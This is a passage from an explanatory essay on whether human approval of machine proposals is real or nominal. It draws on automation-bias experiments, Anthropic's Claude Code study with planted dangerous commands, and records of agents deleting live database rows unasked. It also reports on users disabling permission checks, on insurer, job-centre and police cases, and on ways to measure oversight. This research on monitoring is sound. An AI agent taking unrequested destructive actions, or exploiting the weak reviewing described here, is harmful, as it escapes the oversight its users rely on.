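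The participants in that experiment were members of the public, but experts seem to respond similarly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

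Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for someone who ignores the AI, to 1, for someone who adopts its estimate. An expert who first estimated 20 percent, saw an AI estimate of 40 percent and settled on 30 percent would score 0.5. Reliance was significantly higher when time was limited, but even then the AI's estimates influenced the final estimates slightly less than the experts' own first estimates did.

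In about 7 percent of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after following the AI. These errors were no more common under time pressure, but they were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The AI's estimates still improved the group's overall performance, so removing the AI would prevent these errors but allow others.

Earlier findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. Perhaps they used the time to consider advice they would otherwise have ignored.

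More time may not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated for longer were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but worse at accepting its help when it was right. Participants chose how long to take, and harder cases may have both taken longer and made them more doubtful, so this result can't show what a deadline would do.

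The two newest experiments suggest that people rely on the machine somewhat more when they have less time. They give much weaker evidence that people also approve more of its mistakes. Both may understate the problem on a real approval screen, because their participants had already answered without help, whereas Friday's fraud analyst sees "Freeze this account" before forming an opinion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an earlier experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster when they saw the recommendation first, with similar accuracy, so a manager who wants quick decisions has a reason to keep that order.

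### Who made the time short?

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes "inherent" scarcity of time, which events impose, from "induced" scarcity, which people create by choosing to work faster. Its example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and no commander can extend that time.

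Supporters of AI in early warning hope that software will detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because someone still has to check the alarm. A leader can't tell from a high accuracy rate whether this alarm is one of the rare mistakes. AI systems can also make errors that a human observer would easily avoid, and it is often hard to find out why they reached a conclusion. If the software detects a launch four minutes sooner but its alarm takes five minutes to verify, the leader has one minute less to decide.

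That argument depends on timings that Amoroso and colleagues don't give. Leaders also have to verify alarms from older systems, so the time it takes to verify an AI's alarm should be compared with the time it takes to verify those. If officers can check an AI's alarm against a separate radar as quickly as any other alarm, the earlier warning is a gain. But the argument shows why a faster recommendation doesn't necessarily give the person judging it more time.

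Their example of scarcity that people create is the Israeli military's reported use of AI to list targets in Gaza, where one source described spending about 20 seconds on each. They argue that the pressure came from superiors who expected staff to keep up with the software. A longer list of possible targets doesn't require faster approval. An army could use the same software and give its staff as much time for each target as before, though it would attack fewer targets.

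Competition can blur the distinction. An army may speed up its decisions only because it fears that its rival will, and the rival may then have to respond to faster attacks. A crew facing an incoming missile is short of time regardless of which side sped up first, but its commanders still have some choice about which other decisions to speed up.

The fraud desk has both kinds of time shortage. The bank can't change the fact that thieves can empty an account in minutes. But it decided how many accounts to flag and how many analysts to hire, which left 12 seconds for each case. It also decided that analysts would have to rule on freezing the whole account in that time. If the software held only the four suspicious transfers, that money would stay in the account, the customer could still pay rent, and the analyst would have the afternoon to call the customer.

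## What do people do when they approve machine proposals all day?

Like the imaginary analyst with 300 cases an hour, many people now spend their working day approving what software proposes. Some of the most detailed records of how they do it come from programmers who use AI coding agents. These agents write and test software by running commands on the user's computer, and a bad command can delete files or publish private data. Until August 2026, Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, stopped before each action by default and asked the user to approve or deny it.

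That approval gate has no countdown, so if users approve commands they should refuse, a time limit in the software can't be the reason.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permissions. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

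Only 143 testers blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent (the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects). Anthropic also tested auto mode, an automated check that allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports two of the four combinations of tester and auto mode decisions, and the other two can be calculated from the totals.

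| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check performed about the same throughout.

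With 1,053 people, chance could move the 13.6 percent figure by only about two points either way. It is harder to know how well these testers represent programmers doing their own work. Testers lose nothing if a test environment is ruined, so someone whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers had a reason to be unusually careful, because they knew that someone was evaluating them.

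Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or everyone notices about one dangerous command in seven. An employer could deal with the first problem by choosing reviewers well, but not the second.

The drop from 17 to 5 percent is also hard to interpret because, with a single command, it compares different people instead of following the same people as they tire. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided when the command would appear. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, the group with 50 or more prompts would contain more careless people from the start. Habit or fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but this experiment can't show how much.

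Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Without those figures the two can't be compared fairly, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the same article announced that auto mode would replace permission prompts as the default on several subscription plans a week later. Still, the testers did so badly that moderate flaws in the study wouldn't account for it. If programmers on real projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve 59 percent of them.

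Anthropic's records of real use support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But this wasn't an experiment, and programmers may keep manual approval on because they are working on something risky, which could explain the higher rate of harm in those sessions.

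### Prompts, plans and shortcuts

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many of them are clicking reflexively, but it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

People who use this software are quite willing to reject its proposals. A plan describes the work in terms familiar to the user, and a bad plan could waste the next hour. A permission prompt, however, may show a line of code whose effect depends on which folder it runs in, and it often appears while the user is busy with something else. A programmer might see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

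People may reject plans more often than commands for reasons other than careful review. A user may reject a good plan because they have thought of a better one or changed their mind about what they want, whereas hardly anyone cares how the agent lists the files in a folder. Plans may also be wrong more often. The 13-fold difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully people review plans, and neither rate measures how many bad proposals they approved.

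Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were extremely broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python code to run permits almost any action, including deleting files.

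These users have openly given up approval, which is at least more honest than clicking "yes" without reading. Their choices also affect the 97 percent figure, which covers only the prompts that still appear. The people who dislike prompts most, and might click through them fastest, have got rid of many of theirs.

### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, suggests that people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent.

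Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had not simply lost interest in checking. Users with around ten sessions stopped it in 5 percent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. More experienced users stopped it in around 9 percent.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user changes from a gate to a switch. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and it argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit from not having such laws.

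The August experiment makes this reading more attractive. If approval prompts stop only about one dangerous command in seven, a user who gives them up loses less protection than it seems. But that doesn't make interruption any better at stopping dangerous commands, and people mostly interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which may have prevented serious damage. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, users already had enough help to continue alone.

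Other things could also explain the trends. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. The figures are also averages across many users, so the people who auto-approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt.

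Interrupting an agent works best when its mistakes happen slowly. A programmer who sees the agent spend ten minutes rewriting the wrong file can stop it and undo the changes, but has no time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second. Anthropic acknowledges that software suits this kind of supervision unusually well, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. A fraud analyst can't test an account freeze before it affects the customer, for example by making a rent payment bounce.

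Some evidence suggests that people are less involved when the work is harder. Among agents built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The difference may only reflect that approving each step of a long task is impractical. Even so, people are less involved in the tasks where they would find mistakes hardest to spot.

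Testing whether experienced users supervise better or just less would require planting dangerous actions in their sessions and counting how many they stop in time. The August experiment did this only for people answering prompts.

### Doctors, clerks and police officers

People in offices were approving software's decisions long before coding agents existed. The offices' records mostly show how quickly people approved a result or how often they changed it, with little evidence of whether they were right to do so.

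In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected claims. A system called PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted conditions for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of the company's medical directors to sign the denial. According to internal documents, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

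Cigna's doctors signed in batches. One former doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", which is a fifth of a second per claim and faster than the fraud desk's "approve all" button. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records, so spending more time on each claim would hardly have helped. Cigna sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled.

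Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment of routine claims and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give further details. The 1.2-second figure covers only denials made through this system.

At least one denial was a mistake. Cigna refused to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D test, but seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal, so a doctor who signed a bad denial would seldom find out.

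Polish job-centre clerks had more opportunity to disagree with their software. Between 2014 and 2019 it sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, describe the software as advising the clerks. It scored people using 24 pieces of information, and about a third were placed in the bottom group, for whom job centres did little in practice.

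Clerks could refuse the computer's choice, but they changed or rejected just under 1 in 100 proposals, according to early statistics in *Poland*, an account by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that the software recorded every change and that clerks were expected to type a justification, which they did not need to do if they accepted the result.

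The clerks kept the system's results even though, in a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

The override rate may also miss some of what the clerks did. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks left the final decision to the computer, while others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. Clerks chose which answers to enter during the interview, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work, so they could presumably influence the score before the computer produced it. Those changes would not be counted as overrides, much as the drone operators in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment cancelled attacks without touching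 the veto box.

Spanish police have used a similar tool, VioGén, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers complete a questionnaire, and a formula estimates the risk of another attack, which affects how much protection she gets. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95 percent of cases.

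*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, gives the same figure and credits it to Zurita Bayona. At one point the audit gives it as 95 percent of police officers, which is a different claim, because every officer might sometimes change a score even if officers change only one score in twenty overall. The figure is also twelve years old. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload rises, as one might expect from the fraud desk.

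In 2022 the police accepted VioGén's low-risk rating of Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, and sent her home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which describes her case, also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. If the score is usually better than an officer's own guess, keeping it most of the time may be the right policy, even though some of its errors will be fatal.

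Changing the score can also do harm. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman's risk as low and officers lowered the rating by one category without making further inquiries. In 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect her properly. If override rates were used to measure independent judgment, the officers' change would count as an example of it.

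### What experiments on automation bias have found

The office records don't show whether people approve a machine's proposals because they trust it too much or because they have no time to check it. Researchers can tell the two apart in experiments, because they know which of the machine's answers are wrong.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, is an early and influential study of how people work with automated aids. Participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

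Later work suggests that not everyone trusts machines too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by international experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI were also less likely to correct wrong suggestions. The Polish software's box for a typed justification added this kind of extra effort for every clerk who wanted to disagree.

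These results may overstate automation bias among experts at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine studies used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where people earn more by finishing faster. These workers had no stake or expertise in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. Other studies of this kind did find bias, but it was much weaker. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's advice.

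That is a serious objection to the August experiment, whose testers were professionals but were managing someone else's imitation project. It applies less well to the offices, because Cigna's doctors and the Polish clerks were doing their own jobs. A likely difference is that experts in an experiment usually get the evidence and enough time to examine it, whereas Cigna's doctors got batches of claims without the patient files. Even in good conditions, expertise doesn't remove the problem, since the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study sometimes made mistakes by following the AI.

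*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for human approval, from an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Of these, 11 were needed for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

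One group of 34 people approved or denied every action, taking about eight seconds per decision. They blocked about 60 percent of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones, so they were telling the two apart. Their approvals also varied sensibly with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

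Sixty percent is far above the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment, and the differences between the two suggest some reasons. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the proposals they saw were unnecessary, so they had good reason to expect more. They had also just answered questions about whether an assistant should do such things, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many routine ones, and a person who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has little reason to expect the next to be different.

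But the number of prompts can't be the whole explanation. In a second group of 44 people, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unnecessary ones, which should have been refused. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each decision but blocked only 54 percent of the unnecessary actions, slightly less than the group that reviewed everything.

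A third group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The share of unnecessary actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed every action, although Yan had expected such rules to offer stronger protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant proposed an action. They then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, while the group that reviewed everything approved 40 percent.

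Part of that gap arose because people who chose "never" blocked the action in advance, which removed the more cautious participants from the count of approvals. But even counting their automatic refusals and the actions that ran under "allow" rules, 60 percent of the unnecessary actions went ahead, compared with 40 percent in the group with no rules. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although the experiment didn't test this.

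After the simulated day, Yan asked participants how much control they felt they had, and all three groups reported a lot. The 35 people who had written their own rules felt about as much in control as everyone else, even though 33 of them had approved at least one action that nobody had asked the assistant to take.

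## How can one tell whether an approval is only nominal?

Yan's experiment suggests that asking reviewers how much control they feel is a poor test of how much they have. An approval is nominal if the log shows a human decision that made little or no difference to what the system did. If most approvals of a system's proposals are nominal, the system has effective autonomy, meaning that its proposals settle the outcome in practice, whatever a person's formal role. Engineers and philosophers have proposed at least four ways to tell whether an approval is nominal, and these can give different results for the same analyst.

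### Does the action need the person's yes?

The causal test is whether a decision can take effect without the person. Baum and Laux use it to tell a gate from a switch. On the fraud desk, the analyst passes if no account can be frozen while they are away.

One can apply the test by checking the software's settings, without guessing what the analyst was thinking. The test is also hard to cheat, because a bank whose accounts freeze by default can't pass it by getting analysts to click "approve" more often.

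But Cigna's doctors pass this test, because a doctor who signed fifty denials in ten seconds was as necessary to the process as one who had read every file. A good reviewer can also fail it. The analyst with an hour to veto each freeze, for example, isn't necessary to the process. Baum and Laux soften this by also applying the test to single outcomes, so the analyst who fails it for the process as a whole passes it for any freeze they veto.

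### What would change without the person?

The difference test compares the accounts that were frozen with those that would have been frozen if a device had replaced the analyst and clicked "approve" every time. If they are the same accounts, the human approval was nominal. This is fairer than a comparison with no analyst at all. No account can be frozen without approval, so removing the analyst would stop every freeze, and even an analyst who approved everything without checking would seem to have a large effect.

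The comparison is harder when there are two reviewers. If either the analyst or a supervisor can authorise a freeze and both say yes, neither approval alone made a difference, yet it seems wrong to say that neither person had any part in the freeze. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an existing model that gives each person a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that person's choice decisive. The analyst's choice would be decisive if the supervisor had said no, which is one change, so the analyst's responsibility is one half.

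Under this model, a lone analyst who approves without reading gets a share of 1, because a refusal would have kept the account open. The model is therefore closer to the causal test than it first appears. Douer and Meyer object instead that the model evaluates one known set of past actions, while a designer needs to know a person's average influence over many future cases.

The device comparison also fails for a careful analyst in a month when every proposal is right, because someone who checks all 1,000 and approves them all gets the same result as the device. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. Over 1,000 cases with a 3 percent error rate, that is almost certainly right. Over 20 cases at the same rate, there is a 54 percent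 chance that no proposal is wrong, in which case a perfect reviewer would also approve them all.

### Three analysts and 1,000 freezes

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 freezes in a month, and 30 of them are wrong because the customer is honest. Analyst A rejects exactly those 30, Analyst B rejects 30 at random, and Analyst C approves everything.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 97% | 97% | 100% |
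| Override rate | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Wrong freezes rejected | 30 | about 1 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 100% | about 3% | 0% |
| Correct freezes rejected | 0 | about 29 | 0 |
| Information about which freezes are wrong | 0.19 bits per case | none | none |

The difference test correctly identifies C's approvals as nominal, but B passes it because B changes 30 outcomes. B is probably worse for customers than C, because about 29 honest people still lose access to their money, compared with 30 under C, and about 29 accounts also stay open to thieves.

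The last row of the table puts a number on what A knows and B doesn't. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Someone who knows only that 3 percent of the proposals are wrong has less uncertainty than that about each case:

−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits

A's answer settles whether an account belongs to an honest customer, while B's answer gives no information about this, because the chance is 3 percent whether B approves or rejects the account.

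An override rate means little without a catch rate, the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes part of this point when it warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight and recommends reading individual cases too. If a bank rewarded its analysts for reaching a 3 percent override rate, they could easily meet the target without catching the system's errors.

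Measuring a catch rate requires cases that the bank knows to be wrong, which are hard to get. Complaints reveal some of them, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not complain because they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. A second analyst could also recheck a sample of approvals, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. But at a 3 percent error rate, a sample of 100 of C's approvals would contain only about three mistakes.

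The quickest way to tell is to plant wrong proposals and see whether the reviewer approves them. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that banks periodically mix materially incorrect proposals in with an AI agent's real ones and intercept them before they take effect, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

Planted cases have problems of their own. If an analyst catches 15 out of 30, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the software's real ones, because nearly everyone would refuse an obvious mistake such as freezing the bank's own payroll account. An analyst who expects planted cases may check more carefully. That is one reason *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends them, but it also makes the results weaker evidence about desks that don't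 use them. As with Anthropic's automated check, the bank also needs to know how many correct proposals the analyst refuses.

### The share that the machine does not settle

Douer and Meyer's own measure avoids planted cases, because it needs only a record of what the machine and the person did. It gives the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known:

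Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* / *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) ÷ H(*Z*)

*Z* is the action that the whole system carries out. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the data the machine collected, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selected. H is uncertainty in bits, and the slash inside the brackets means "given". A score of 0 means the machine's part fully determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means the outcome doesn't depend on the machine. When a machine sorts cases into two kinds and a person makes the final decision, Douer and Meyer shorten the formula to H(*Z* / *Y*) ÷ H(*Z*), where *Y* is the machine's classification.

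The measure has been applied to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator is perfectly rational, combines the weapon's verdict with their own observations, and can always overrule it. When the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as the operator to the difference between targets and non-targets, the operator's share drops below 20 percent, and above three times it is close to zero. The share is low because the operator's observations add little to the weapon's verdict.

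The score is also the same whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it. Baum and Laux consider approval and veto different in kind. The two views are compatible, because Douer and Meyer leave out time and assume the operator always makes a choice, whereas approval and veto lead to different outcomes when the operator doesn't respond.

The measure does not distinguish A from B. Suppose the bank has 100,000 accounts, the software flags 1,000, and only those can be frozen. For both A and B, the uncertainty left after the software's verdict is about 0.0019 bits per account, out of a total of 0.079, so both score about 0.025. C scores 0. Counting only the 1,000 proposals doesn't help, because the software's verdict on them is always "freeze" and so removes none of the uncertainty. A and B then both score 1, while C's score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

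The measure therefore separates C from the other two but can't separate A from B, because it doesn't depend on whether a freeze was right. The full formula can wrongly rank B above A. If A finds the 30 mistakes by rereading data that the software already had but misinterpreted, those data completely determine A's answers, so A scores 0, while B's random choices still count as a human contribution.

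Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that B isn't the rational operator of their weapon example. Their measure is useful for predicting how much a competent person could add to a planned system, and it can be used without anyone being harmed. Auditing a real reviewer would require another variable for whether each proposal was right, so the bank would again have to plant cases.

A higher score can also be a bad sign. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, report two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The share of the outcome that participants took on closely followed the model's predictions, with one exception. People who were bad at the task but had a much better system relied on it too little, so their share was larger than it should have been. (Readers who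 look up the formula should use the earlier paper, because the 2019 one subtracts the wrong term when it expands the numerator.)

### Could the person have refused?

The capacity test assesses a reviewer's working conditions rather than their answers. To pass, the reviewer must have had enough time, information that didn't come from the machine, the competence to judge it and the authority to say no. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes tests of this kind to replace the bare claim that a human is in the loop. It calls arrangements that only look like human control "fictional human oversight".

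*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests ways to measure most of these. For time, it suggests comparing how long a typical review takes with the time allowed, and counting the cases waiting. For information, it suggests auditing the decision records for missing evidence. For competence, it suggests having reviewers do the task without the machine and seeing how many planted faults they find.

Authority is harder to measure, because reviewers may have a "deny" button but not dare to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defines authority as the ability to override the system without harming one's career in a workplace that measures throughput. By that standard, Cigna's monthly scorecard of cases handled is a warning sign. So is the Polish job centres' rule that clerks had to justify their decisions only when they disagreed with the computer; the same book recommends written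 reasons for agreement too. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making organisations accountable for their use of language models, adds that effective review depends on the institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override.

The bank can run this test before any accounts are frozen, which is a big practical advantage. Failing it is also strong evidence that a reviewer's approval is only nominal. An analyst with three quarters of a second per account, or a doctor without the patient's file, can't be checking the proposal, and no planted case is needed to show it.

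A reviewer's confidence and access to testing tools are weak evidence that an approval is more than nominal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed defects that produced no visible error. They had testing tools, but ran generic checks rather than tests that would have exposed those particular defects.

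A defender of the capacity test could answer that these people weren't competent to do the review, so they should have failed the test. That may be right, but if our only evidence of their incompetence is that they missed the mistakes, we are measuring their catch rate rather than their capacity. The test also can't detect a competent analyst who has plenty of time but doesn't use it to review.

### Does the system respond to reasons?

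*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza hold that someone controls an action if the process that led to it is their own and responds to strong reasons for acting differently. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors, even when they could easily save a person in the street, lacks this control.

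Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people and machines working together. They aim to define "meaningful human control", the much-disputed standard that people should have real and not merely formal control over a system's important actions. They set two necessary conditions for it.

The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so it would have behaved differently if the facts or reasons had been different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies. Researchers found that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Fraud-detection software could make the same mistake by learning to treat 3 a.m. transactions as theft. It would be right most of the time, but it would freeze the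 account of a nurse who pays her bills during a night shift.

The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system properly understands it and their own responsibility for what it does. Responsibility can trace back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. For the same reason, operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they should. If a pilot discovers mid-flight that the system won't, and couldn't have known earlier, the designers may be responsible. On the fraud desk, responsibility would probably trace back to the managers who gave the analyst 30 seconds for forty accounts.

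The tracking test distinguishes the three analysts correctly. When A is reviewing, an account stays open if the customer has moved abroad and freezes if a thief has the phone. When C is reviewing, it freezes either way, and with B it stays open only by luck. No other test works as well for B, although proving that A would have acted differently in other circumstances again requires planted cases.

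But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the reasons the system has to track can be those of designers, programmers or legislators instead of the operator's. Suppose people who understand fraud very well build excellent software, and the bank has C approve its output. The software tracks its builders' reasons and its actions trace back to them, so the arrangement may well be under meaningful human control even though C's approvals are nominal. The test applies to the system as a whole, so a system can pass even if it would work equally well without the approver.

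Wood (2026) thinks tracking is too demanding a condition for control. His counterexample is a smart thermostat that learns to keep an office at the temperature its owner likes. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition could fall ill. The thermostat doesn't track the owner's moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood says the owner still controls the thermostat, but uses that control badly.

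He concludes that people can control a fully autonomous machine without approving its actions as they happen. They can do so by choosing where and when it runs and what it may act on, if they understand it well enough to foresee the results. But he calls many decision-support tools "will-offloading", because people defer to them and stop making their own choices, even if they formally make every final decision. At the bank, a manager who sets careful limits on what the software can freeze may have more control than an analyst who approves each freeze.

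Wood is right that people can misuse a tool they control, but his example is a weaker objection than it looks. "Control" can mean power over a device, or a guarantee that the device's actions fit the reasons for them. A thermostat's owner needs only power over the device. A bank that requires a person to approve every account freeze presumably wants that guarantee, since it could have set limits on the software without hiring anyone.

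### Free approval from a narrow list

All four tests start when a proposal appears, but the software may have influenced the analyst much earlier. Baum and Laux point out that two people with the same causal role can differ in whether they form their judgment independently of the system or through it. A person who forms it independently, like a judge who weighs a risk score against their own reading of the case, could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means, while a person who forms it through the system couldn't have reached the same judgment without it.

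One example is an intensive care doctor who works for a long time with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The doctor's own idea of a dangerous case gradually comes to resemble the software's, and this remains true even when the doctor overrides it. A fraud analyst could change in the same way. After two years of reviewing flagged accounts, the analyst might see a new phone followed by four transfers and call the customer already half convinced that it is theft.

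It isn't always bad for a system to shape a person's judgment. Baum and Laux also describe a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries in a computer overlay on the patient. Removing the overlay would make the surgeon's judgment more independent and probably worse. That influence becomes a problem when the same person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, because they are likely to miss the ones they have learned to make themselves. An analyst could catch most planted cases and still miss those mistakes, if the people who planted the cases had learned about fraud from the same software.

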